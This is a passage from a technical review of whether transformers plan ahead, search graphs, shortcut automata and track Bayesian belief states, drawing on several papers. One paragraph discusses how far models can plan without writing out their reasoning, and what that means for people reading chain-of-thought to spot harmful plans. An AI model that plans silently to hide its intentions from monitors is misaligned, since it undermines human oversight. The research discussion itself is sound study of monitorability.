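Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, later trained ordinary transformers successfully with the edges fully shuffled. The eight-layer models saw up to 100 million examples, with new graphs generated throughout training. Without further changes, they still failed on the smallest graphs, which had nine nodes, but several changes each helped on their own.

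| Change to training | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Hide or replace some of the path nodes in the input | learned on small graphs |
| At each step, rank all the remaining nodes of the path in order | learned on small graphs |
| Train on arms with side branches, test on plain arms | learned on small graphs |
| Name any node of the arm as the goal | learned on small graphs |
| Mix arms of different lengths | learned on small graphs |
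| First write down which first node belongs to which last node | 4 of 80 runs succeeded |

In the example, if the prompt names node 2 as the goal instead of node 7, the first node, 8, is only one lookup away, which is easy to learn. A model that can do this needs only one more lookup when the goal is node 7. Mixing arm lengths also gives the model easier cases to learn from. Hiding node 8 while the model predicts node 2 has a similar effect, since the model then has to find node 2 from the goal. Frydenlund concludes that the task is learnable when training includes easier parts of it. Preventing the cheat is unnecessary, because mixing lengths helps even though the model can still copy every node after the first.

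Under the failed change in the last row, the models learned which nodes were first nodes and which were last nodes, and could sort them, but could not match them up. Matching requires following an arm from one end to the other, without choosing between arms. So the hard part seems to be joining shuffled edges into an arm, and "planning" may be too strong a word for what the task tests.

Saparov and colleagues had trained transformers successfully on similar graphs, and Frydenlund attributes their success to the mixture of lookaheads and graph shapes they used. None of the changes in the table scaled well, although the largest graphs had only five arms of 14 edges. Saparov and colleagues also had trouble with larger graphs.

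Together, the two Frydenlund papers attribute the failure mostly to the training signal. The architecture can express a solution, and it learns one when the examples include easier steps. The architecture still has some effect, because shuffled edges are harder for a model that can attend only to earlier tokens. When each arm's edges appeared in order but interleaved with those of other arms, an ordinary transformer learned the task on small graphs with no other change. Bachmann and Nagarajan were right that this training setup fails, but the fault is narrower than next-token prediction in general. Their suggestion that the same problem would affect story writing, where the author must plan the ending in advance, remains untested.

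### Measured ceilings

If easier examples make the difference, removing them all should show how much lookahead a model learns without them. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) did this in *The Depth Ceiling* with models of very different sizes. They trained each model on graphs with one arm length and one number of arms, and asked only for the first node, so there was no path to copy from. They left out arms of two edges, where the first node is the goal's neighbour. The "depth" in the title is the length of the arms, not the number of layers.

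To compare graphs with different numbers of arms $k$, they rescaled accuracy so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}.$$

A model passed at a given arm length if it performed above chance (at a significance level of $10^{-5}$) for at least one of five arm counts between 2 and 10.

| Model | Training examples per graph type | Longest arm passed |
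|---|---|---|
| 8-layer transformer, from scratch | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted without examples | none | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted with three examples | none | 7 |

Xu and colleagues switched off GPT-5.4's written reasoning, so it had to answer directly. The small transformer had 1.6 million parameters, and giving it 32 layers, more heads or more width did not let it solve arms longer than three edges. This limit is consistent with the earlier failures, which occurred on arms of four edges or more. Large models did much better than the small transformer on graphs with many arms, but gained far less on long arms. For example, Qwen2.5-7B perfectly solved graphs with ten arms of three edges, where the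 small transformer failed.

The limits were sharp. Qwen2.5-32B had a skill of at least 0.98 on arms of four edges and about 0 on arms of five. Accuracy usually rose to chance level first, as the model learned to name some neighbour of the start. It then either jumped to nearly 100% or stayed at chance while the model memorised its training graphs.

Models could use a strategy on longer arms than they could discover it on. Qwen3-32B learned nothing useful when Xu and colleagues trained it on arms of six edges, but after training only on arms of five, it stayed above chance on arms of six, seven and eight. Its layers could therefore carry out more steps than it could learn by training directly on the longer arms. The small transformer showed the same gap. Xu and colleagues first trained it to write the backward path, then removed the written steps one at a time, and it learned to solve two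 arms of six edges without writing anything.

The models seem to solve the task by chaining backward from the goal. On graphs that were too hard for Qwen2.5-7B, 95% of its wrong answers were nodes further out on the correct arm, as if it had started from the goal and stopped too soon. In the small transformer, attention moved from the goal towards the start over successive layers when there were four or five arms. Xu and colleagues did not intervene on the activations to confirm that this was backward chaining.

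The ceilings are less certain than the table suggests, because the larger models had much less training data. GPT-4o had 100 examples for each type of graph, a thousandth of what the small transformer had, so the table can't isolate the effect of size. The strict pass mark also misses some ability. Without examples in its prompt, GPT-5.4 failed at six edges, but its skill there was positive for all five numbers of arms and averaged 0.19. Across those 500 answers, its accuracy was about seven standard deviations above chance.

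Xu and colleagues see their results as encouraging for AI oversight. If models can't plan far ahead silently, they have to write out their reasoning on complex tasks, and people can read it for signs of harmful plans. The evidence supports this only for strategies that a model has to discover all at once. With the curriculum of Huang and colleagues, even Qwen3-0.6B reached a lookahead of 256. Ordinary training data probably contains easy and hard versions of many problems too, so five or seven steps is not a safe upper limit for how far language models can plan without writing out their reasoning.

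### Filling in the path from the end

A model that doesn't have to write from left to right can avoid the difficult choice. A discrete diffusion model starts with an answer that is all blanks and fills them in over several passes, beginning with those it is most confident about. Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, compared such models with next-token models built from the same 12-layer transformer. They counted how many new graphs, up to 50 million, each model needed before it got more than 95% of test paths entirely right. As the graphs grew, the number rose steeply for the next-token models and much more slowly for the diffusion models.

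The diffusion models filled in the path from the goal back to the start, which requires only one lookup per step. Trainin and colleagues then changed the task to check that this explained the models' advantage.

| Task | Next-token model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Write the path from start to goal | slow to learn | fast |
| Write the path from goal to start | fast | fast |
| Write only the first node after the start | slow | slow |
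| Write the path when the prompt gives its first two nodes | fast | fast |

The diffusion models' advantage disappeared whenever both models had to learn the same kind of step. This is better evidence than the filling order alone, because it shows that the diffusion models were just as slow when they couldn't work backward.

In another experiment, the graph branched near both the start and the goal, and the prompt also named a node in the middle of the path. The diffusion model filled in the path outwards from that node rather than from the end. Its accuracy fell as it filled in more nodes per pass. On paths of 20 nodes, it got 99.6% of nodes right with two per pass, 76% with four and 36% with eight. Diffusion models that write long outputs one block at a time may also lose part of the benefit of filling in nodes out of order, because the end of the path is not yet available while they write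 the first block.

Trainin and colleagues call backward filling a computational shortcut and conclude that the diffusion models have not learned to look ahead. However, the number of passes grows with the length of the path, so backward filling is not a shortcut in the sense used for automata. The models do every step of backward chaining and use the nodes they have already filled in as a scratchpad.

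The same paper shows that next-token models can learn the original task if they are trained to predict every token of the prompt as well as the path. Models that Trainin and colleagues trained this way reached more than 95% accuracy in most settings, while 50 million examples were not enough for models trained on the path alone. It is unclear why the extra training works, but some edges in a shuffled list are partly predictable from earlier ones, so it may teach a model to keep track of how edges connect.

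These next-token models learned in two jumps separated by a long plateau. The first jump came at the same point as the diffusion models' only jump, which suggests that both had just learned to follow single edges. A model on the plateau looks much like one that has hit a ceiling. Trainin and colleagues' models got past the plateau on arms of four edges, where the small transformer of Xu and colleagues had failed. Trainin and colleagues used larger models and up to 500 times as many examples, but their models failed when they were not trained on the prompt, which suggests that extra data alone would not have been enough. Xu and colleagues trained their models only on the answer, so some of their ceilings may reflect that choice.

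## Does writing out the steps replace a shortcut with a search?

A model that must choose the right branch without writing anything has to look ahead within a single forward pass. If it can write out steps, it can take a branch, find that it reaches a dead end and backtrack. Written steps make search possible with very few layers, but they don't guarantee that a model will search, and a model trained with them can later learn to answer without them.

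### What an output token adds

An example from Saparov and colleagues has the edges 8→4, 8→3, 4→1, 3→6 and 2→3, with node 8 as the start and node 6 as the goal. A model that has to pick the right neighbour of node 8 immediately must look two steps ahead. A depth-first search can begin with the wrong branch and write

8, 4, 1, 4, 8, 3, 6.

It goes down to node 1, which has no outgoing edge, returns through node 4 to node 8, and tries the other branch.

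Each move depends only on the edges leaving the current node and the trace so far. The search follows an edge to a node that isn't in the trace yet or, if there is none, goes back to the node from which it first reached the current one. Checking the trace keeps the search from going in circles. The model writes each move as a token, and the next pass starts from there, so a model with $L$ layers that writes $m$ tokens can carry out a chain of about $L \times m$ dependent steps.

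Writing out the search takes more output. The search enters each node other than the start at most once and returns from it at most once, so a graph with $N$ nodes can take up to $2(N-1)$ moves, even if the goal is close to the start.

### Written states on automata

In Liu and colleagues' scratchpad experiment, each training sequence alternates inputs and states. For the parity string 10110101, the sequence begins with input 1, state 1, input 0, state 1. At test time the network fills in the states itself, one per pass. To find the last state, it needs only the last bit, 1, and the previous state, 0.

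However, all eight bits are still in the input, so the network can still count the 1s without using the written states. With the scratchpad alone, the transformers did no better on longer sequences. Liu and colleagues therefore added a recency bias, which shifts attention towards nearby positions. Counting requires equal attention to all positions, so the bias favours the one-step update. The researchers didn't expect the bias to help on its own, because without written states the parity still depends on distant bits.

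With both changes, transformers trained on strings of length 40 made no mistakes on strings of up to 128 symbols in either parity or bracket matching. On parity, they also made no mistakes when the share of ones varied from 5% to 95%. Ordinary transformers fail both kinds of test, while an LSTM, which updates its state one step at a time, passes them. These results are good evidence that the networks learned this recurrent solution, though the evidence comes from their behaviour rather than their activations.

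The cost is speed. A string of 128 symbols now takes 128 passes in a row, where the shortcut takes one.

### Written search on graphs

Saparov and colleagues gave their models a graph and the start of a depth-first search, and asked for the next node. Their traces leave out the return moves, so the example becomes 8, 4, 1, 3, 6. After node 1, the model has to go back past two visited nodes and find node 3 in a single prediction. Long backtracks are rare in random graphs, so the researchers made all backtracking distances equally common in training.

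Three layers were enough to learn the task at every graph size tested, whereas path merging in a single pass needs more layers for longer searches. Training still became harder as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 35 nodes, larger models learned from fewer examples but needed far more computation overall, because each example took so much more to process.

The trace format caused part of the difficulty with long jumps. When the researchers inserted random numbers of blank tokens between the nodes of the trace, a seven-layer model learned to backtrack over greater distances. This change resembles the random position shifts that helped transformers on longer automaton inputs. The difficulty with long jumps doesn't explain the trouble with larger graphs, because those experiments already included every backtracking distance equally often.

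In a second format, selection-inference, the model first selects a visited node that has an unvisited child and then names such a child. For example, after the edges 8→4 and 4→1, the right answers are 8 and then its unvisited child, 3. Four-layer models did well at selecting the node but poorly at naming the child when graphs were large, and making the models bigger didn't help. This is surprising, because selecting the node requires considering all visited nodes, while naming the child requires considering only the edges that leave one node.

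Both experiments test single steps that follow a correct trace. They don't measure how often a model would complete a whole search from its own output, where one wrong node could cause errors in later steps.

### Climbing a tree with one layer

In *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that a one-layer transformer can learn through training to find paths in trees by writing out the steps. They use the same task as Brinkmann and colleagues, whose six-layer model climbed at most five edges from the goal in one pass.

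To go from the goal to the root, the transformer needs one attention head. At each step, the head compares the current node with the child in every edge, attends to the edge that matches, and outputs that edge, whose parent becomes the current node. If $a_i$ is the vector for node $i$, the trained matrix $B$ has to satisfy

$$a_i^\top B\, a_j = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } i = j, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

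As $\alpha$ grows, nearly all the attention falls on the matching edge. The node vectors must be linearly independent, so they need at least as many dimensions as there are possible nodes.

To produce the path from the root to the goal, the model first writes the path from the goal back to the root and then reverses it. A second head detects when the path has reached the root and switches the model to the reversal stage. Yang and colleagues prove that gradient descent trains the two heads to perform these roles and that the solution works on unseen trees.

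Writing out the path replaces the layers that the deeper model needed, but it involves no search, because each node on the way to the root has only one parent. The training examples also show the backward path first, so the model doesn't have to learn that order without being shown it.

### Why two layers suffice for depth-first search

Directed graphs with forks, loops and dead ends do require a search. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) measures the capacity a transformer needs for this search by its "representation size", the number of heads times the width times the number of bits per value. This is roughly the number of bits one attention layer can deliver to one position.

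They first prove that a one-layer transformer needs a representation size of order $N^2$ on dense graphs, even to find the only edge that leaves a given node $q$. The prompt lists the source and target of each edge as separate tokens. Suppose Alice encodes $M$ bits in a graph with $M$ edges by giving each edge one of two possible targets, depending on its bit. Bob then picks any edge and changes its source to $q$. The model outputs that edge's target, which reveals the bit.

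With one layer, the target tokens can't receive any information about their sources before the final position attends to them. Their contribution to the answer is therefore the same whichever edge Bob picks, so it must contain all $M$ bits. A graph with $N$ nodes can have about $N^2/9$ such edges, or 110,889 for a thousand nodes.

A second layer avoids the problem because the first layer can copy each edge's source to its target's position. The first layer also copies each node of the trace to the next position, so every position in the trace describes a move. The second layer needs two heads. The forward head adds support for every node that the current node has an edge to and subtracts support for every visited node. The backtracking head attends to the moves into and out of the current node. Each move to a child cancels with the move back, leaving only the node from which the search first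 arrived. This node gets less support than an unvisited child, so the model backtracks only when no unvisited child is left.

| Trace so far | Forward head supports | Backtracking head supports | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 and 4 | none | 4 (or 3) |
| 8, 4 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 8, 4, 1 | none | 4 | 4 |
| 8, 4, 1, 4 | none | 8 | 8 |
| 8, 4, 1, 4, 8 | 3 | none | 3 |
| 8, 4, 1, 4, 8, 3 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

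This construction has a representation size of order $N \log N$, which is close to the minimum because the model has to distinguish $2^N$ possible sets of visited nodes. It reduces only the amount of information that attention has to carry. Both networks still have weight matrices with about $N^2$ entries, and a dense graph still takes about $N^2$ tokens to write down.

The one-layer result for trees doesn't contradict the lower bound. In Yang and colleagues' model, each input vector already contains both ends of an edge, so no layer has to join them. A tree also has only $N-1$ edges, far fewer than the dense graphs in the proof have.

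### Adding look-ahead to the search

The two-layer network doesn't use the goal to choose a branch, only to know when to stop. With $k \geq 3$ layers, Ma and Sojoudi construct a transformer that looks

$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps ahead before each move. If an unvisited child is close enough to the goal, the model moves there, and otherwise it continues the ordinary depth-first search. Three layers look two steps ahead, six layers nine and eight layers 33. The additional layers double their reach each time, as in path merging.

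In the example, a model with three layers can tell at node 8 that node 3 leads to the goal, so it writes 8, 3, 6 and skips the detour. A written search can therefore contain a computational shortcut inside each step. This doesn't guarantee the shortest path or an exponentially faster search, because the test shows only whether a child is within range, not which child is closest. The construction also lets every token attend to later ones, which most language models don't allow.

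### What the training proof assumes

Ma and Sojoudi also prove that gradient-based training can find the two-layer search, but they fix much of the network beforehand. The first layer already copies the right information, and the second layer already has the construction's value and output matrices. Training adjusts only the matrices that determine where the two heads attend.

All training examples use the same graph with different node labels. A chain of three edges leads from the start to a hub, and the hub has $K$ children with no outgoing edges. The goal has no incoming edge, so the search must visit every child and return to the hub after each one. The loss covers only the part of the trace that goes from the hub's parent to the hub, through all its children and back to the parent.

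The starting weights are also special, in that they are small and symmetric under relabelling of the nodes. In two of the four trained matrices, matching nodes start with higher weights than other pairs. The training data have the same symmetry, so throughout training each matrix has one value for matching nodes and another for all other pairs, which reduces the analysis to eight numbers. Ye and colleagues found essentially the same form in their connectivity networks.

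It also explains how one graph can teach a general rule. Once the forward head attends to edges whose source matches the current node, it does so in any graph. Ma and Sojoudi prove that after enough training time $t$ with learning rate $\alpha$, the loss on any valid trace in any directed graph with $N$ nodes is at most

$$C_{N,K}\,(\alpha t)^{-(N-1)/N}.$$

In a test on 64,325 search states from 300 random 16-node graphs, the errors fell at the predicted rates. This confirms the mathematics, but the test used the same fixed components, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce them.

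### Removing the written steps

Written steps can also be a temporary aid during training. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, first trained transformers to write every state of a semiautomaton, then removed the states from the training sequences one at a time, starting with the earliest. In the parity example, the network first learns to write all eight states. It then has to give the second state directly from the first two bits, later the third from the first three, and so on until it writes only the eighth.

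The experiments used counters and the permutations of three objects, with sequences of 15 to 25 inputs, 30 training runs per setting and mostly four-layer networks. Networks trained from the start to give only the final state failed to learn. Liu and colleagues had more success with shallow transformers on longer sequences, but they supplied the correct state after every input. When the written steps were removed gradually, many networks reached more than 95% accuracy while writing only the final state.

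The result is a shallow shortcut, at least for these automata, because some one-layer networks succeeded and one layer can't perform 25 updates one after another. Tsilivis and colleagues also compared networks with 4, 10 and 25 layers and about the same number of parameters on a counter modulo 7. The shallower, wider networks did better, even though a 25-layer network had enough layers to perform one update in each. This comparison is weaker evidence, because very deep, narrow networks may simply be harder to train.

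The shortcut was also less reliable than writing out the steps. As the researchers removed more steps, accuracy fell on inputs whose sums were rare in training but stayed high on ordinary inputs. Liu and colleagues' parity networks also failed on rare counts. More layers helped on parity but not on counters modulo 3 or 5.

Counters modulo a prime number were the hardest to learn this way. Tsilivis and colleagues offer a possible reason. A network can count modulo 15 by counting modulo 3 and modulo 5 separately, and they prove that the width it needs grows with the sum of these factors, here 8, rather than with 15. But this doesn't explain all their results. The factors in the theorem are powers of primes, so 16 doesn't split up, yet the counter modulo 16 was easier to learn than the one modulo 13.

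They also prove that removing steps can work for a harder version of parity, in which only $k$ of the $d$ input bits matter and the network must find out which. There are 5,200,300 ways to choose 12 relevant bits from 25, and, as with the lookups in the path-star task, a nearly correct guess does no better than chance. The written steps give the parity of the first relevant bit, then of the first two, and so on, so the network can find the bits one by one.

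The proof uses a one-layer transformer with simplified attention and a built-in parity function. After training, the network adds up the relevant bits and applies this function to the sum, so training begins with a sequential procedure and ends with the counting shortcut.

This doesn't settle what happens on graphs. Xu and colleagues removed the written steps from their path-star task, but their eight-layer transformer had enough layers to follow the six-edge arms one edge at a time, so it may have kept doing so.

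The same network can also learn both to give the final state directly and to write out all the steps. Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers on a mixture of traces of every length, with a hint that gave the required length of the answer. Some of these networks could do either, depending on the hint. A correct trace therefore doesn't show that a model needs its steps to reach the answer.

### Do the proofs conflict with the experiments?

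The proofs and the experiments are compatible because they concern different questions. Ma and Sojoudi show that part of a network can learn depth-first search for a fixed number of nodes if the other parts are already in place. Saparov and colleagues measured how hard it is to train whole networks as graphs grow. The theorem gives no growth rate for the constant $C_{N,K}$ as $N$ increases, so the required training time could rise steeply without contradicting it. The tasks also differ, since the traces in the proof include every return move and those in the experiments include none.

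All three learnability proofs supply something that an ordinary network would have to learn. The proof for the tree model supplies the connection between the two ends of an edge, the one for depth-first search supplies the whole first layer, and the one for parity supplies the parity function. The parity network in the proof is right on every input, while the trained networks failed on unusual sums. Tsilivis and colleagues think the main reason for the difference is that the trained networks had to learn the remainder step themselves.

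For depth-first search, the corresponding test would be to train all the weights of a two-layer transformer on traces with return moves and measure how training time grows with the size of the graph. Ma and Sojoudi say the next step for their theory is end-to-end training on a wider range of graphs.

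## Do transformers also shorten step-by-step probabilistic inference?

In the automaton and graph tasks, the input determines the right answer exactly. Many other sequences give only uncertain evidence about the process that produced them, so a model that predicts the next symbol has to estimate the probabilities of several possible states. The textbook method updates these probabilities in sequence, with one step per symbol. Transformers with far fewer layers than that still compute nearly the right probabilities, and in the simplest case researchers have worked out much of how they do it.

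### Belief states

A hidden Markov model is the probabilistic counterpart of an automaton. It has a finite set of states, moves between them with fixed probabilities, and emits a symbol at each step. An observer sees only the symbols, and the observer's belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far.

Suppose a process has two states, A and B. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or switches with probability 0.1, then emits a symbol. State A emits "a" with probability 0.8 and "b" with probability 0.2, and state B does the reverse. An observer initially assigns probability 0.5 to each state and then sees two a's.

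For the first "a", the chance of a switch doesn't change the probabilities, because the two states are equally likely. The observer multiplies each probability by the chance that the state emits "a", which gives 0.40 for A and 0.10 for B, then divides both by their sum, 0.50, to get 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B.

Before the second "a", the possible switch lowers the probability of A to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Multiplying by the emission probabilities gives 0.592 for A and 0.052 for B, and dividing by their sum gives 0.92 and 0.08.

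In general, let $\eta$ be the belief state, written as a row of probabilities, and let $T^{(x)}$ be the matrix whose entry $(i,j)$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ and emitting $x$. The belief state after symbol $x$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the entries above it.

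The division can be done at the end, which leaves a product of one matrix per symbol. Matrix multiplication is associative, so the pairwise merging that works for automata also works here and takes about $\log T$ rounds for $T$ symbols. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer of logarithmic depth for a related algorithm that also estimates the matrices from the input.

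Inference would be even easier if the hidden state never changed. The logarithm of each probability would be a constant plus one term for each symbol, a special case of a formula in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026). In the example, each "a" would multiply the odds of A by four and each "b" would divide them by four, so the network would only have to count the symbols. Counting fails when the state can switch, because old evidence then matters less than new evidence.

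### Reading the beliefs from the activations

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained four-layer transformers to predict the next symbol of such processes from up to ten previous symbols. Their main example, Mess3, has three states and three symbols. It stays in its state with probability 0.9 and emits that state's own symbol with probability 0.85. A belief state for Mess3 consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The belief states that Mess3 can produce form a fractal in that triangle.

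For every possible input, Shai and colleagues recorded the 64 activations $a$ at a position in the last layer and fitted a linear map to the correct belief state $b$:

$$b \approx W a + c.$$

The mean squared error was about 0.0004, a typical error of 0.02, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. A map fitted to 20% of the data did about as well on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

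Mess3 is not a very demanding test, though. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that Mess3's belief states are a linear function of the probabilities for the next symbol. A network that stored only its next-symbol prediction would therefore pass too.

The other process in the 2024 experiments, RRXOR, does distinguish belief states from next-symbol predictions. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and starts again. Once the observer knows where a group of three begins, the first bit doesn't affect the prediction for the second, but the observer has to remember it to predict the third. Shai and colleagues compared distances between pairs of belief states in the activations with the corresponding correct distances. The $R^2$ was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, compared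 with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions.

No single layer contained this structure, so the regression had to use the activations of all layers together. This gives the regression more freedom to find a pattern, and the paper reports the shuffling and held-out checks only for Mess3. Shai and colleagues also mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. A network can therefore predict well without storing beliefs in this form, so the claim that trained networks do store them this way rests on experiments.

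*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) later found the same kind of structure in a transformer that learned to predict two processes that influence each other. A linear map recovered the beliefs about each process with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992.

Shai and colleagues did not test how their networks compute the beliefs. Four layers are too few to apply ten updates one after another, but just enough to combine ten matrices by repeatedly multiplying them in pairs.

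### Adding up the evidence

Several of the same researchers then studied transformers with too few layers even for pairwise merging. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer transformers on versions of Mess3 with different probabilities, again using inputs of up to ten symbols.

They propose that attention handles each symbol separately. Let $\pi$ be the belief before any symbol, and let $\Pr(S_d \mid z_s)$ be the belief about the state at position $d$ of someone who has seen only the symbol $z_s$ at position $s$. Attention then computes

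$$\pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \bigl[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \pi\bigr].$$

Each term in the sum is the correction that one symbol would justify if it were the only evidence. None of the corrections depends on another, so a transformer can compute them all at once.

In the two-state example, an "a" on its own raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.8, a correction of +0.30. Each further step multiplies this correction by 0.8, because the process may have switched states since the "a".

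| Symbols | Corrections, oldest first | Sum for A | Exact belief in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | +0.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| a, a | +0.24, +0.30 | 1.04 | 0.92 |
| b, a | −0.24, +0.30 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| a, a, b | +0.19, +0.24, −0.30 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

After two a's, the sum is 1.04, which is too high to be a probability. In the exact update, the second "a" adds little because A is already likely, but the sum includes its full contribution.

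For Mess3, the formula predicts that the corrections shrink by a factor of $1-3x$ per step, where $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. At $x = 0.15$ this factor is 0.55. Attention to a symbol in the trained transformer should fall by the same factor with each step of distance, whatever the symbols are, and Piotrowski and colleagues found that it did. As predicted, the vectors that attention copies also had one direction per symbol, each towards a corner of the triangle. But the input vectors at the first two positions pointed the opposite way from the prediction, and the researchers don't know why.

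When $x$ is above 1/3, the factor is negative, and the process is more likely to move to any particular other state than to stay. Evidence for a state is therefore evidence against it one step later and evidence for it again after two steps. At $x = 0.5$, the correction is multiplied by −0.5 after one step, +0.25 after two and −0.125 after three. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't produce this alternation, but two heads can if the vectors they copy point in opposite directions. In the experiments, one-head transformers had the wrong geometry and predicted worse, while two-head transformers learned the predicted solution.

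This is much better evidence about the computation than a successful regression, because the theory predicted the attention pattern, the copied vectors and the number of heads, and any of these predictions could have been wrong.

However, the formula applies only to a narrow class of processes. It closely matched the activations after attention when each state emitted its own symbol with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, but did less well outside that range, and the Mess3 version in the earlier experiments used 0.85. The formula fails for RRXOR. If we work out the corrections, each symbol's correction is exactly zero from the next step on, because a single bit gives no information about later states unless it is combined with others. Attention that followed the formula would therefore use no information from earlier positions and could never predict the third bit.

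### Correcting the sum

In the one-layer networks, the feedforward part turns the sum into something close to the exact belief state. It has no access to other positions, so it can only transform what attention has delivered. Piotrowski and colleagues describe its effect as a smooth stretching and compressing of the fractal, but they have no formula for it.

The two-state example shows why the correction can be complicated. The sequence "b, a" has a lower sum than "a, a, b" but a higher exact belief, so no rescaling that preserves the order of the sums could correct both. The feedforward part would need a more irregular function or other information, such as the current symbol.

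In networks with more layers, attention in the later layers can use these partly corrected beliefs instead of single symbols. The conference version of *Constrained Belief Updates* extends the analysis to such networks and reports that the later layers refine the first layer's result.

Attention can also lose information that the exact belief contains. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) examines 45 trained transformers whose one working attention layer averages two symbols, each of which gives evidence about a hidden cause. The exact belief takes five values, but the belief after attention takes only three. These three values show which way the evidence points, or that the two symbols disagree, but not how much evidence there is.

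A network can thus represent the correct posterior, the probabilities after all the evidence, without computing it by the standard recursion. The recursion uses the probabilities after nine symbols to compute those after ten, whereas a one-layer transformer computes both in parallel and can't use either to compute the other.

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) describes a sequential process in which successive layers rule out more and more hypotheses. Removing any single layer increased the calibration error more than tenfold, so the network needs all of them. But the process advances layer by layer rather than symbol by symbol, so the finding is compatible with a shortcut.

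### Beliefs in language models

Pretrained language models can predict hidden Markov models they first encounter in a prompt. Balcells and colleagues gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 such processes. The language models had to infer both the process and its current state. Late in the sequences, linear maps recovered the belief states with a peak $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the language model and the process.

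The researchers also replaced the part of the activations that represents the belief at the last ten positions. In the final third of the layers, this shifted the models' predictions towards those implied by the new belief, while inserting a random belief did not. The result is hard to interpret because a belief state contains the next-symbol probabilities, and changing those alone might explain the shift. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge they haven't settled whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions.

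The predictions were less impressive than the regressions. In the four main examples, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as a method that uses only the last 4 to 11 symbols. For most processes and models, the activations contained enough information to predict better than the models did.

Dai, Gao and colleagues argue that language models in fact use a short window. They first trained a one-layer transformer on a single process with three states. The model's attention fell mostly on a few recent symbols, and its output weights almost matched those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight symbols. They then compared several candidate methods in Qwen3-1.7B by patching in the quantities that each method would compute. A predictor based on the last four symbols had the strongest effect across the two kinds of process tested. They conclude that language models do not carry out optimal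 iterative inference.

Depth alone rules out updates made one symbol at a time, since 28 layers can't apply 2,000 of them in a single pass. The claim about the window is more interesting but less secure. For the window method, the experiment patched scores for the next symbol. These are closer to the model's output than a belief about hidden states, so patching them might have a stronger effect for that reason alone. Patching in the exact belief also successfully changed the predictions.

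A window can be a good approximation when the influence of past symbols fades quickly. In Mess3 with $x = 0.15$, a symbol's correction shrinks to about 0.25% of its original size after ten steps. But in one of the processes in Dai, Gao and colleagues' comparison, each step multiplies a correction by 0.9, so about two thirds of it remains after four steps. The model's predictions for that process were still closest to those of a window method, which is better evidence for the claim than the patching results.

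Beliefs may also be easy to read from a model trained on ordinary text because the text itself reveals the current state. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), a hidden process with eight states influenced the wording of documents, and a linear regression recovered the belief state from a model trained on them. But the $R^2$ for a control model that had seen the eight states equally often came within about 0.08 of the trained model's. The paper attributes this gap to the trained model's knowledge of which state tends to follow which. Most of what the regression recovered therefore required only recognising the current state from the text, not inferring how the states change.

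## How can one tell a search from a shortcut inside a trained network?

A transformer can compute nearly correct beliefs without updating them symbol by symbol, and it can output valid routes without exploring a map. Whether we can say such a network searches depends on how we define search and how much the available tests can establish.

### What a search could require

Textbook depth-first search represents candidates (the nodes it could visit next), tests them against a goal, records where it has been, and does more computation on larger problems. The two-layer network of Ma and Sojoudi, which writes out its search, has all four properties, but mechanisms that work within a single pass often have only some of them.

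The number of layers is fixed in a single pass, so growing work here means that a network needs more layers to get the answer right.

| Mechanism | Candidates | Test against the goal | Record | Layers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward chaining in a tree | none, one node at a time | does the chain from the goal reach the current node? | the chain so far | one more per edge |
| Path merging | the current node's neighbours | does a neighbour's set contain the goal? | sets of reachable nodes | one more when the distance doubles |
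| Matrix powering | all pairs of nodes | none, the input names no goal | lists of reachable nodes | one more when the distance triples |
| Spectral navigation | edges at the current node | how close is each to the goal's edges? | none | two at all distances tested |
| Memorised reachability | possible next nodes | does the stored table link them to the goal? | none during the pass | one |
| Degree heuristic | none | none | none | one |

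Only path merging has all four properties that a narrow definition of search requires. A broader definition, which requires only candidates and a test against the goal, also covers spectral navigation and memorised reachability.

The broad definition is too inclusive, because nearly every language model would count as searching. The last step of every language model scores each token in its vocabulary, and those scores can depend on a goal mentioned in the prompt.

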